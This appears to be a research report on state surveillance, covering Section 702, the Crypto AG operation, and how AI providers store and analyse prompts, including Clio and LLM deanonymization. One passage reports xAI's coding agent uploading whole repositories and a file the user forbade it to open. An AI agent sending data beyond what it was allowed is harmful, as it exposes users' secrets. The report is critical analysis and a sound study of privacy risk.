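The government had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025. That was 20 percent more than in 2024 (291,824) and almost four times as many as in 2013 (89,138), the first year for which it published a figure. The database contains messages from many more people, because targets exchange messages with people who are not targets. If each target had exchanged messages with 50 people who were in touch with no other target, the database would contain messages from more than 17 million people. The real number could be much higher or lower, and the agencies have never published an estimate of how many Americans are included.

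The government's best-known argument for the program is that more than 60 percent of the President's Daily Brief, the intelligence summary prepared for the president, relies on it. More precisely, according to PCLOB's staff, 63 percent of the brief's articles in 2025 contained Section 702 information that the NSA had reported, up from 59 percent in 2024. "Relies on" somewhat overstates this figure, because an article can contain such information without depending on it. The figure also doesn't measure how much the agencies could have learned by other means. Even so, a single source that appears in most of the articles that intelligence advisers choose for the president must be among the most productive the United States has.

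Section 702 contributed to 24 percent of the NSA's intelligence reports in both 2024 and 2025. CIA Director John Ratcliffe told Congress in March 2025 that it was responsible for 70 percent of his agency's successes against the spread of advanced weapons. According to PCLOB's staff, information collected under Section 702 also helped foreign police arrest people who were planning to attack a major concert in Europe, and it led the FBI to warn a former senior official whom Iranian hackers had been researching.

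Nearly all of this evidence comes from agencies that want to keep the program. The staff had access to classified material, but the board's members never voted on the report because too few were in office to form a quorum. The daily brief figure is harder to inflate than a list of success stories because it covers every article rather than a selection. It is also the best public measure of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman describe. The SWIFT program produced leads for terrorism investigations, whereas Section 702 supplies intelligence on what foreign governments are doing. It can do so mainly because foreigners use American email and cloud services.

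### Americans' messages and foreigners' rights

The political dispute in the United States is over how Section 702 affects Americans. The government can't target them under the law, but it collects their messages to and from foreign targets and can then search what it has collected for an American by name without a warrant. McKinney (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* that the program routinely sweeps in Americans' emails, messages and calls. Critics call the searches a way around the Fourth Amendment, because the FBI would need a warrant to get the same messages directly from the American's email provider. Supporters answer that the government has already collected the messages lawfully, and that the searches often help it warn Americans targeted by foreign hackers or spies.

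The FBI misused these searches on a large scale before 2023. It has since cut them sharply, from 119,383 search terms relating to Americans in 2022 to 57,094 in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Justice Department audits found that 98.66 percent of the searches in the first year after the 2024 law followed the rules. Some of the decline may have improved privacy less than it appears, since the department has anecdotal reports of agents reading through the data by hand to avoid the paperwork a search requires. Searches involving politicians, journalists, religious groups and other sensitive subjects rose from 227 in 2024 to 839 in 2025.

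The proposals before Congress would not protect foreigners, because they would require a warrant only for searches about Americans. American courts also generally don't apply the Fourth Amendment to foreigners abroad. The main protection for the foreign people and institutions targeted by the program is an executive order that President Joe Biden issued in October 2022.

The order requires surveillance to be necessary and proportionate, and it lists twelve legitimate objectives and four prohibited ones. Under the order, agencies may collect trade secrets to protect national security, but not to give American companies a commercial advantage. Residents of approved countries can file complaints, which officials and a special review court investigate.

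These protections have some force, and the surveillance court hears about improper targeting of foreigners as well as Americans. But the president can change the order without Congress. As with the SWIFT data, few people ever learn that they have something to complain about. Only individuals can use the complaint process, so it doesn't help a foreign ministry or company whose secrets the NSA has read. The exception for national security is also wide, since a foreign firm's work on advanced chips could be both a trade secret and a security concern. The EU's highest court struck down two agreements on sending personal data to the United States, in 2015 and 2020, largely because it found the protection against American surveillance inadequate. Washington issued the 2022 order to try to satisfy the court.

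### The lapse of June 2026

Congress had renewed Section 702 each time it was due to expire, but failed to do so in 2026. The Senate rejected an extension on June 5, when seven Republicans joined the Democrats, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass one on June 11, and the law lapsed the next day. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blames Republican leaders for refusing to allow votes on reforms. According to ABC News' *Clayton confirmation as DNI could pave way for extension* (2026), another reason was that senators distrusted Bill Pulte, a housing official whom President Trump had made acting intelligence director.

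Collection continued because the surveillance court had approved a new one-year certification in March. The law's transition rules keep existing orders and directives in force until they expire, and continue to protect the companies from lawsuits. The Yahoo case depended partly on the same question. The Protect America Act had already expired when the surveillance court ruled in 2008, but the court found that it could still enforce directives issued under the act. A company that stopped cooperating now would therefore probably lose in court.

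The arrangement lasts until March 17, 2027 (Sledge, 2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*). In November the Attorney General and the heads of the CIA and national intelligence urged Congress to restore the law, warning that delay would endanger lives. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, described a plan to attach it to the annual defense bill. Supporters in both parties want to act before January, when Democrats take control of Congress. Jim Himes, the leading Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, expects "a very different 702" if they don't (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has long opposed the program in its present form, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

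The public still can't read the court's March opinion. The legal deadline for declassifying it passed in September, according to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026). As of December 4, no vote on renewal had been reported.

If Congress does nothing by March 17, the government will generally need an individual court order for each target whose messages it wants from an American company. It will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one, which many current targets may not be. In 2025 the government had 606 targets under the parts of the act that require such orders, against almost 350,000 under Section 702. The court could perhaps handle several times as many targets as it does now, but not hundreds of times as many. Two Republican committee chairs asked the administration in June to look for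 other ways of collecting the same intelligence and, if necessary, to draft an executive order. An executive order could expand what the NSA itself intercepts abroad, but it probably couldn't replace Section 702 directives, because the government's power to compel an unwilling American company comes from Congress.

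## Secret ownership of a supplier: Crypto AG

A government that owns a company can direct it without a law to compel it. In June 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the Bundesnachrichtendienst (BND), secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss firm that made encryption machines for governments. Through the firm, the two agencies sold many of those governments machines whose messages the agencies could read. The BND gave up its half in 1994, and the CIA kept the firm until 2018. The operation is best known by the code name Rubicon.

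Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* describes Crypto AG as the preferred supplier to 80 to 90 percent of the world market in the 1970s, so whoever controlled its designs had much the same advantage as the owner of a hub. The firm wasn't strictly a hub, because its customers' messages never passed through it, and the agencies had to intercept those messages themselves.

The Washington Post, the German broadcaster ZDF and Swiss television revealed the operation together in February 2020, as DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts. They had obtained German intelligence papers and an internal CIA history of almost 100 pages, which they did not publish in full. The GPDel, the Swiss parliament's committee for overseeing the intelligence services, received its own copy of the history. The GPDel's *Fall Crypto AG* (2020) finds no reason to doubt that the history is genuine,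 although the history gets many details about Switzerland wrong. The fullest account is by Crypto Museum's founders, who advised the journalists on technical matters.

### From an informal deal to a purchase

Boris Hagelin, the Swedish engineer who founded Crypto AG, made his fortune in the Second World War by selling the US Army the design of a cipher machine. After the war most countries used his equipment, and American codebreakers could read much of the traffic it encrypted. They risked losing that ability with his next model, the CX-52. William Friedman, a leading American codebreaker and a friend of Hagelin's, persuaded him to sell the best machines only to countries that Washington approved. The agreement was unwritten for most of the 1950s. In 1960 the CIA put it in writing and agreed to pay Hagelin $600,000 for lost sales and $75,000 a year for his advice.

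At first, the agreement only kept strong machines away from certain countries. In the mid-1960s, electronic circuits began to replace mechanical wheels. Crypto AG had little experience with electronics, so the NSA designed the encryption and the company built it into its products. The agencies could now supply weak machines to their targets instead of hoping the targets would choose them.

In 1967, when Hagelin was in his seventies, the French and German intelligence services offered to buy him out. The Americans joined the Germans and kept the French out. The price was 25 million Swiss francs, or about $5.75 million.

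The buyers hid behind several layers of ownership. Crypto AG belonged to a Liechtenstein entity whose shares had no registered owner, so whoever held the certificates owned the company. The Liechtenstein law firm that administered the entity believed that a Munich trust company was the buyer. The trust company believed it was acting for the agency that managed the German government's property. The BND then passed half the shares to the CIA without telling either firm. If anyone asked, the electronics company Siemens, which advised Crypto AG on its designs, could pretend to be the owner.

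### How weakened encryption works

The sender and receiver of an encrypted message share a secret key. Crypto AG's electronic machines turned the key into a long stream of seemingly random bits and combined that stream with the message. The receiver's machine produced the same stream from the same key and used it to recover the message. If the design is good, an eavesdropper can do little better than try every possible key.

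Suppose a machine has 2<sup>64</sup> possible keys, about 18 billion billion. A computer that tests a million keys a second would need almost 600,000 years to try them all. But if the designer has built in a hidden regularity, someone who knows about it can rule out all but 2<sup>40</sup> of the keys. The same computer can test those in 13 days. The customer still sees 2<sup>64</sup> possible keys and output that looks random.

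These numbers are only an illustration, but the real machines worked on this general principle. They generated the stream with shift registers, which are rows of bits that move one place at each step while the machine calculates a new bit from selected positions. Peter Jenks, an NSA mathematician, found a way to arrange them so that the stream looked random but a codebreaker who knew the design could exploit it. According to Crypto Museum, only one machine, a device for encrypting speech, transmitted the key along with the message, although some press accounts claimed that the machines did so in general. With the other machines, the NSA still had to do a great deal of computing on Cray supercomputers.

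Anyone who finds or hears about such a weakness can use it. During the Falklands War of 1982, the NSA refused to help Britain read Argentina's messages, so the Dutch navy, which had learned to break the machines, showed the British how. Swiss intelligence also obtained the technical details and used them to read foreign messages. The owners of Crypto AG could not fully control who used the flaw they had put into their customers' communications, whereas a court order gives data only to the agency that serves it.

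### How much the agencies could read

According to reports from February 2020, more than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's machines, or about 130 in some versions. Kornbluh (2020), of the National Security Archive, a private research center in Washington, writes that the CIA used rigged machines to spy on more than 100 countries. Sweden, Switzerland and, at first, all NATO members could buy strong machines, so not every customer was a target. Crypto Museum lists 62 states that the leaked documents identify as targets, along with the United Nations, and thinks the full list is probably longer.

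The leaked documents also say that Crypto AG at times accounted for over 40 percent of the NSA's machine decryption. This is a share of the messages the NSA decrypted by machine, not of all the world's secret messages.

The CIA credited the operation with about 90 percent of the BND's diplomatic reporting. This figure is less certain because it is one agency's estimate of another's work. The partners shared the messages they intercepted but not what they decrypted, and Crypto Museum says that the CIA never found out how successful the Germans were. But BND officials contributed to the CIA's history of the operation and may have supplied the number.

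Other figures better show the effect of the weakened machines. In 1977 the NSA could read about 57 percent of the encrypted messages it intercepted, and it estimated that without Crypto AG the share would have been 29 percent or less. By about 1980 it could read 96 percent of the intercepted messages from electronic machines whose design the Americans or Germans had influenced, but only 7 percent of those from the new machines of Gretag, a Swiss competitor that refused to cooperate. Greater care by Gretag's customers could hardly explain so large a gap, though it may have contributed. All these numbers come from agencies describing their own success, but they were writing for colleagues, not the public.

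The value of the decrypted messages depended on who sent them. In 1988 the NSA decrypted 19,000 Iranian messages, 80 to 90 percent of Iran's traffic. When the United States invaded Panama the following year, decrypted messages revealed that the country's ruler, Manuel Noriega, was hiding in the Vatican's embassy.

### Why governments trusted the firm

Switzerland belonged to no military alliance, and the GPDel observes that other states had little reason to expect a threat from it. Governments that wouldn't have bought encryption from an American or German agency bought it from a Swiss company with a famous founder. The machines also protected them from most eavesdroppers.

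The Soviet Union and China never became customers, so the operation gave Western agencies little direct access to their two most important adversaries. Several countries friendly to them did become customers. In 1988 Swiss police learned that Warsaw Pact intelligence services were trying to get Crypto AG's machines through third parties, perhaps to study them. The users with the most to hide may build their own systems, which seriously limits what an owner can learn from a supplier.

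Other governments that bought the machines later became suspicious. Italy and Egypt found weaknesses by 1976, Yugoslavia in 1978 and the Argentine navy in 1979. The company's own engineers caused its owners almost as much trouble, since most of them didn't know who owned it and tried to make good machines. Peter Frutiger, the head of research, gave Syria a strong replacement for a weak design, and the company fired him in 1977. That year, according to the GPDel, the former head of research told the Swiss federal police that American and German intelligence owned the firm and had it weaken machines for export. The police asked the army's communications specialists to examine one. The specialists took until 1982 to get a suitable machine from a neighboring country, and a year later they reported that they could neither prove the charge nor rule it out.

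### Why so many customers stayed

When a customer found a weakness, Crypto AG usually offered a new design that fixed it but left the machine's messages readable. The Argentine navy accepted such a design in 1979. According to Crypto Museum, the Argentines mainly wanted help exploiting the same weakness against their neighbors, and a promise that the company wouldn't warn those neighbors.

After the Falklands War, Argentina learned that Britain and the United States had broken its communications. Crypto AG sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematics professor who worked for the company and knew who owned it. He told the Argentines that their enemies had broken only an old type of voice scrambler, and that the digital machines were safe. They believed him and kept buying. Chile threatened to switch to an American supplier, Datotek. Widman replied that Datotek would never get an export license,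 knowing that the NSA could block one.

Customers who left Crypto AG were often no better off. Egypt moved to an Austrian firm, Mils Electronic, which the BND controlled. Crypto Museum lists more than a dozen other manufacturers that Western agencies owned or influenced. The agencies also ran smear campaigns against Gretag. A government that couldn't test a machine itself had no reliable way to tell an honest supplier from a dishonest one, so suspicion of Crypto AG was not enough reason to choose a rival.

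Even the Swiss authorities bought weak machines, from a Swiss manufacturer other than Crypto AG. Swiss television identified it as Omnisec, according to *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), and reported that its customers included the country's own secret services and the bank UBS. The GPDel concluded that Crypto AG itself never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who had experts able to check them. It recommends that the government keep its own code experts and buy from Swiss-owned firms that develop and build their machines in Switzerland, which few countries could afford to do.

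Omnisec may also have given the United States a way to read bank messages long before the SWIFT subpoenas of 2001. According to Crypto Museum, the CIA pushed the American telephone company AT&T to take over Gretag in 1991 because the agency wanted to control the machines that encrypted SWIFT's traffic. Gretag had just sold that part of its business to Omnisec, without knowing that the CIA owned Omnisec too. Whether American agencies then read any of SWIFT's messages remains unknown.

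### What an owner can do without a court order

A company that receives a Section 702 directive can at least challenge it in court. Crypto AG's customers saw no legal process, and most of its employees knew no more than the customers did. No court limited whom the owners could spy on or why.

The owners therefore decided between themselves which countries would get machines whose messages they could read. The NSA wanted to sell these machines to almost everyone, while the BND objected to spying on allies. The NSA mostly prevailed. By the late 1980s it had removed Greece, Italy, Spain, Portugal, Turkey and Belgium, all members of NATO, from the list of countries allowed strong machines. Widman thought joint ownership kept the two agencies honest and had doubts once the CIA took sole control. According to a BND officer, the Americans then changed some of the designs so that the Germans could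 no longer read the messages. The CIA says it kept sharing the results.

Switzerland did not stop the operation either. The Swiss foreign intelligence service knew from the autumn of 1993 who owned Crypto AG. But when the federal police investigated the company in 1994, the service told them it had no evidence of foreign intelligence involvement. The police questioned Hans Bühler, a former salesman, and 20 other people connected with the company, but never identified the owners. Successive defense ministers heard nothing about the operation until 2019. The GPDel holds the Swiss authorities partly responsible, because their intelligence service later received technical details with American consent. Experts quoted by Swissinfo disagree on whether this broke Switzerland's neutrality.

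Unlike a court order, secret ownership limits how openly the owner can use what it learns. In 1986 President Ronald Reagan cited intercepted Libyan messages as proof that Libya had bombed a Berlin discotheque. Iran, another customer, then questioned Bühler about the machines. In 1992 it arrested him and held him for nine months, although he knew nothing about the weaknesses. The White House refused to let the CIA contribute to his $1 million bail, so the BND paid all of it. The company then fired Bühler, who took his suspicions to the press. The affair made the German government nervous enough to leave the partnership.

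The need for secrecy may also have discouraged the United States from acting on the messages it read. The National Security Archive's *Operation Condor Countries Used Crypto AG Devices Without Realizing the CIA Owned the Company* (2020) reports that the South American dictatorships that hunted their opponents together in Operation Condor used Crypto AG's machines. Kornbluh asks what American officials knew about such crimes and whether they had a duty to expose or stop them.

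The SWIFT program and PRISM both continued after newspapers exposed them, because their legal basis didn't depend on secrecy. Crypto AG survived the press reports of the 1990s, which it denied and the police could not confirm, but it could hardly have survived the documents published in 2020. A new company had taken over its foreign business and may have known nothing of the CIA's role. Within five months of the publication, it announced plans to lay off 83 of its 85 employees.

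By then, however, advances in public cryptography had made the operation much less valuable. Academic interest in encryption grew quickly from the late 1970s, and by the late 1980s the NSA expected that it would soon struggle to design weaknesses that outside experts couldn't find. Later, governments no longer had to rely on a manufacturer's word that a secret design was safe, because they could encrypt their messages with software based on published methods such as the Advanced Encryption Standard, which cryptographers around the world had examined.

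## What an AI provider receives and how it can be analysed

The published encryption methods that made firms like Crypto AG less necessary can protect a prompt on its way to an AI provider, but the provider can usually still read it.

### The path of a query

Suppose an official in a trade ministry asks a chatbot to shorten a negotiating paper. The app encrypts the prompt with TLS, the standard protection for web traffic, before sending it, so someone who taps the cable can collect only metadata.

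The prompt becomes readable again at the edge of the provider's network, which another company may run. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the network firm Cloudflare decrypts requests sent to OpenAI's regional addresses for the United States and Europe. OpenAI's servers then check the text for misuse with automated filters and pass it to the machines that run the model.

A language model retains nothing from one request to the next. To continue a conversation, it must receive the earlier messages again, or a summary of them. A chat app's provider stores the conversation for this purpose. A business that builds software on the model can store the conversation itself and send it with each new message, so the provider doesn't have to keep a copy.

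By default, OpenAI keeps a log for detecting abuse, which may include the prompt, the answer and the filters' results. It may also keep the model's intermediate calculations in encrypted form for up to 24 hours, so that processing a repeated prompt takes less computation. Some customers can choose the region where OpenAI stores their content, but this choice doesn't cover account details or usage statistics. A European ministry's documents may therefore stay in Europe while the record of who used the model, and how much, is stored elsewhere.

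Other customers reach a model through a cloud company. When a ministry uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon processes the prompts under its own terms, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. This adds a company whose machines handle the readable text.

### What files, agents and memory add

A chat message contains what the user typed or attached. A user can also upload a file once and refer to it in later prompts. OpenAI and Anthropic keep such files until the customer deletes them or they expire.

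Coding agents send more, because the model selects which files to read. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally runs on the programmer's machine and sends Anthropic prompts that include the contents of files it has opened. The web version copies the entire repository (a project's files and their history) to a machine that Anthropic manages, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*.

An agent's software can also send far more than the model needs. In July 2026 a researcher who publishes as cereblab recorded the traffic of Grok Build, the coding agent of Elon Musk's company xAI. In one test on a 12-gigabyte repository, about 192 kilobytes went to the model, while 5.1 gigabytes, nearly 28,000 times as much, went to xAI's cloud storage through a separate channel. The researcher also planted a file, told the agent not to open it, and recovered it from an intercepted upload along with the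 project's full history. Such a history can contain passwords that programmers deleted from the current files years ago. Turning off the "Improve the model" setting did not stop the uploads, because it controlled training, not uploading, according to The Hacker News (2026). Willison (2026) recounts one user's report that the program, run in their home directory, uploaded their login keys, their password manager's database and their photos.

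The tests show that xAI received and stored the files, but not that anyone read them or trained a model on them. In the same researcher's comparison, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex uploaded no such bundle. After the report appeared, xAI stopped the uploads with a change on its own servers, and Musk promised to delete everything uploaded so far. But a later version still contained the upload code, so xAI could have turned the uploads back on without an update. The researcher caught the uploads because they left a machine the researcher controlled. Outsiders have no comparable way to check what a provider does with data on its own servers, including whether the provider has deleted the data.

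Either the customer or Anthropic can store long-term memory. With Anthropic's memory tool, the customer's software stores the model's notes, and Anthropic receives them only when the model consults them. When Anthropic hosts the agent, its servers keep transcripts of everything the agent did until the customer deletes them. Anthropic also offers organizations a system for auditing their staff's use of Claude. By default, the system stores transcripts from coding and office agents on employees' machines for six years.

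### How long providers keep the data

Most of the standard terms allow 30 days or leave the decision to the customer. The table draws on OpenAI's developer documentation and *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), and on Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* (for consumers) and *How long do you store my organization’s data?* (for businesses).

| Type of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
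|---|---|---|
| Consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, but up to 5 years if the user allows training |
| Business chats | As long as the customer chooses, then up to 30 days | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Prompts from customers' own software | Usually 30 days | 30 days |
| Stored files and hosted agents' sessions | Until the customer deletes them | Until the customer deletes them |
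| Suspected misuse | Longer, if OpenAI needs them to prevent harm | Up to 2 years |

The five-year period dates from 2025, when Anthropic required consumers to choose whether to let it train on their conversations (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic says that if they agree, it may use whole conversations and data from its browser extension, but not the raw contents of connected services such as Google Drive unless someone copies them into the chat. Users who later opt out can't remove their data from models Anthropic has already trained. Neither company trains on business customers' data unless the customer agrees.

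The terms that apply to a government depend on how its officials get access. An official who uses a personal account falls under the consumer terms, while a ministry that buys a subscription gets the business terms. Anthropic lists Claude Gov, its version for governments, among the commercial products whose prompts it doesn't train on by default, but it doesn't mention Claude Gov in its published retention periods. Governments may negotiate stricter terms in contracts that aren't public.

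Some businesses have zero-retention contracts, under which the provider's machines still process the readable text of prompts and answers but don't store it. These contracts have exceptions that are easy to miss. If a programmer at a company with such a contract uses Anthropic's file storage, the request goes through and Anthropic keeps the file. Anthropic may also keep a conversation for up to two years if its filters flag it. OpenAI keeps images that its filters flag as possible child sexual abuse material, and it may tell a customer that particular models are no longer available without retention.

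Since June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, even from customers with zero-retention contracts. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says this is because some attacks become visible only across many requests. A person may try hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, and a filter that checks each prompt separately would miss the pattern. Anthropic says that its staff can't read these conversations by default, that only a few approved reviewers may read flagged ones, and that a log they can't alter records every access.

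Anthropic says that when customers use these models through Amazon, the retained data stay in Amazon's cloud. But AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says customers must turn on a setting that instructs AWS to retain their data and share them with the model's provider as that provider requires. Both statements can be true if Anthropic doesn't currently ask for the data, but customers have still agreed to more sharing than Anthropic says takes place.

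In August 2026, OpenAI announced a different approach, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across requests while the customer keeps the content. The system sends OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presents this as an alternative for organizations that can't accept a rival's retention rules. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Anthropic now plans to let customers hold the monitoring data themselves, and it offers some of them temporary exemptions in the meantime. Competition probably puts some pressure on providers to retain less, but a dominant provider would face much less of it because its customers would have no alternative.

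### When a court forbids deletion

A court can order a provider to keep chats it has promised to delete. The New York Times and other news organizations, which are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, suspected that users who had evaded the newspaper's paywall were especially likely to delete their chats. On May 13, 2025, the magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user asked for deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig. 5.13.25 Order ECF No. 551*).

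The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team users, and businesses that sent prompts from their own software without a zero-retention contract. The Enterprise and education versions were exempt. Businesses with zero-retention contracts were also exempt, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI appealed, and in October 2025 the two sides agreed to end the general duty to preserve chats, effective September 26. OpenAI still had to preserve what it had already collected, except for data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and to keep saving the outputs of certain accounts, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could open the preserved chats and that it wasn't handing them to the newspaper at that time.

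A private lawsuit unrelated to intelligence gathering suspended the deletion terms of one of the world's most widely used AI services for more than four months. Users could do nothing about it except stop using the product. The episode suggests that a contract under which the provider stores nothing protects old prompts better than a promise to delete them after 30 days.

### How Clio sorts a million conversations

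A large provider receives millions of messages every day, far more than its staff could read, so stored prompts would be of limited use if only people could analyse them. Anthropic built a system, Clio, that uses the company's own models to do most of the reading. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works.

1. A model extracts features from each conversation, such as its language and a short summary of what the user wanted. If someone asks for a caption for a video about marketing a small business, the summary describes that request in a sentence.
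2. Another program turns each summary into a list of numbers, called an embedding, such that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, *k*-means, then sorts the embeddings into groups. The marketing request lands among other requests for social media captions, even if they share few words.
3. A model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and description.
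4. The system arranges thousands of groups into a hierarchy. The captions belong to social media content, which in turn belongs to digital marketing.

Analysts can then explore the result on a map or as a tree and see, for instance, which topics are growing or unusually common in one language.

Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on a random sample of one million conversations from Claude's free and Pro versions in October 2024. Building websites and mobile apps was the largest category, at more than 10 percent. In smaller groups of conversations, people wanted help interpreting dreams or running fantasy role-playing games, or were designing ways to manage road traffic. A separate comparison of languages showed that conversations in Japanese and Chinese were more likely to discuss care for the elderly. The researchers didn't have to guess these topics in advance, so the method is useful to someone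 who doesn't yet know what to look for.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers had Claude write 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92 percent in every language. On a similar set about harmful subjects, its accuracy was 84 percent. These tests are easier than real use because the categories are broad and a model wrote the conversations to fit them.

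However, a check on real data supports the results. Reviewers compared 200 conversations with their summaries and judged 96 percent of the summaries accurate. The figure was 93 percent for the half chosen at random, and most errors were omissions from long conversations about several subjects. When a model rated how worrying the same conversations were, its ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the reviewers' own, where 1 is perfect agreement. That result may matter more for intelligence work than the grouping does, because it suggests that a model can be used to select the conversations that deserve a person's attention.

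### The safeguards an operator could remove

Clio has four layers of privacy protection. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. The system discards groups that contain too few accounts or conversations. The model that describes each group is also instructed to omit private information, and a final check removes any description that still contains it.

The researchers used an automated auditor to measure the effect on 5,000 conversations. About 10 percent of the raw conversations could identify a person, a small group or a specific organization. The share fell to about 1.5 percent after the summaries, and the auditor found none in the final descriptions. The auditor was a model, but it was right on 98 percent of 1,237 test examples.

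An operator can change or remove all four protections. Two are instructions in ordinary language, which an operator can rewrite in a minute, for example to tell the model to list names and employers instead of leaving them out. The operator can also lower the minimum group size to one and skip the final check. Clio doesn't support analysis by location, but a provider could easily add this if it recorded where its users connect from.

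For safety investigations, Anthropic already runs a version of Clio without the protections of a minimum group size and a final check, and a few authorized employees can link the results to individual accounts, as Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms. Anthropic used this version to find networks of accounts that were producing search-engine spam, although none of the individual conversations broke its rules.

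Before the 2024 American elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about US politics and voting, then grouped them with Clio to look for abuse. Staff reviewed the suspicious groups and removed some accounts, mostly for producing campaign material. Anthropic had a legitimate reason for this and published what it did. But it set the topic with a sentence in a prompt, and a different sentence would have picked out conversations about sanctions or troop movements.

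Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is poorly suited to finding a single secret and can overlook a conversation that resembles no other. An operator that knew what it was looking for could skip the grouping and ask a model the same question about every conversation. Anthropic excludes trusted organizations with zero-retention contracts from its analyses. Their conversations would be harder to search because Anthropic doesn't store them, although a provider could in principle analyze prompts as they arrive.

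### Working out who wrote the text

A provider usually knows which account sent a prompt, but the account may belong to a whole ministry or to someone using a false name. Earlier research showed that language models can infer traits such as age or occupation from what a person writes online. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can also identify the person.

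The researchers started with 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages, so the researchers could check the results. A model turned each user's posts into a profile and removed names, links and usernames. An AI agent then searched the web for the person. It correctly identified 226 users (67 percent), named the wrong person in 25 cases and gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

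Their second test is closer to a provider's situation, because the text came from conversations with an AI. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from 125 interviews its model conducted with scientists about how they used AI in their research, and had published the results. The researchers ran the agent on the 33 scientists who had discussed their past work. It named 11, and nine appeared to be correct. The researchers had to judge the matches themselves, so the number of correct matches is uncertain.

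Lermen and colleagues also built a cheaper method for large collections. Much like Clio, it extracts features from each person's text and compares embeddings to find likely matches. A language model then evaluates the best candidates and assigns a confidence level. When 99 percent of its answers had to be right, the method linked 45.1 percent of Hacker News users to their LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1 percent for an older method without language models. On a harder task, linking accounts that discussed films in different Reddit communities, it found only 2.8 percent of the matches.

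These rates probably overstate the danger to someone trying to stay hidden, because people who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page aren't being careful, and some of their posts surely reflect that. But the researchers had only the text and public websites, while a provider also has details such as login times and payment records. The results are a reason to doubt that removing names makes a stored conversation anonymous, especially if the provider keeps it for five years.

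### What it would cost to read everything

If 10,000 officials each send 20 prompts a day, and a prompt with its attachments averages 2,000 tokens, they produce 400 million tokens a day. At about four bytes a token, this is 1.6 gigabytes, and a year of it would fit on an ordinary one-terabyte drive. Storage costs therefore don't explain why some providers delete prompts after 30 days.

A day's prompts contain about 300 million words. A person who reads 250 words a minute gets through 120,000 in an eight-hour day, so reading everything would take 2,500 people.

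A model could do this for very little money. Each dollar in its price per million input tokens adds $400 a day. Tamkin and colleagues give prices from late 2024, when Anthropic charged $0.25 per million input tokens for Claude 3 Haiku, the small model that would write Clio's summaries, and $3 for the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The prompts alone would have cost $100 a day with Haiku and $1,200 with Sonnet. If each prompt also comes with 300 tokens of instructions and the model writes a 100-token summary, as in Clio's estimate, the totals are $140 and $1,680 a day, or about $51,000 and $613,000 a year.

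These are retail prices, and a provider would pay only its own costs. Agents would raise the total, but even if the officials' agents sent 100 times as much text, summarizing it with the small model would have cost only $14,000 a day at those prices, which is little for a national intelligence service. Much of that text would also be repetition, which the provider could leave out.

Checking what the model finds would probably cost more than having it read the prompts. If it wrongly flagged one prompt in a thousand, analysts would have to examine 200 false alarms every day. At the error rate that reviewers found for randomly chosen conversations, 14,000 of the 200,000 daily summaries would be inaccurate, mostly because they left something out. The provider could have a better model reread the most promising prompts before a person looked at them, but it would still need people who understood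 the subject well enough to tell an important document from a routine one.

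## What prompts, code and documents reveal about states and firms

Outsiders rarely see what officials type into an AI model, but two published cases give some idea. One comes from a British minister's ordinary work and the other from an account linked to Chinese law enforcement.

### A British minister's questions

In March 2025 the British government released seven questions that Peter Kyle, then its science and technology secretary, had asked ChatGPT in his official role. *New Scientist* had obtained them under freedom of information law, according to The Independent's *Tech secretary asks ChatGPT for policy advice*. The full text is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Kyle asked which podcasts he should appear on, which of those had the most listeners, and why small and medium-sized British businesses were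 slow to adopt AI. He asked twice what "digital inclusion" means. He also asked for a layman's explanation of antimatter and a succinct way to explain "quantum".

None of this is secret, but a foreign government could have learned from it that Kyle wanted a wider audience, was thinking about small businesses, and either didn't know a term he needed for his job or was checking how to put it. It could easily have identified him, because he began the first prompt with his title. People often tell a chatbot who they are and what they are working on because more detail gets them a better answer.

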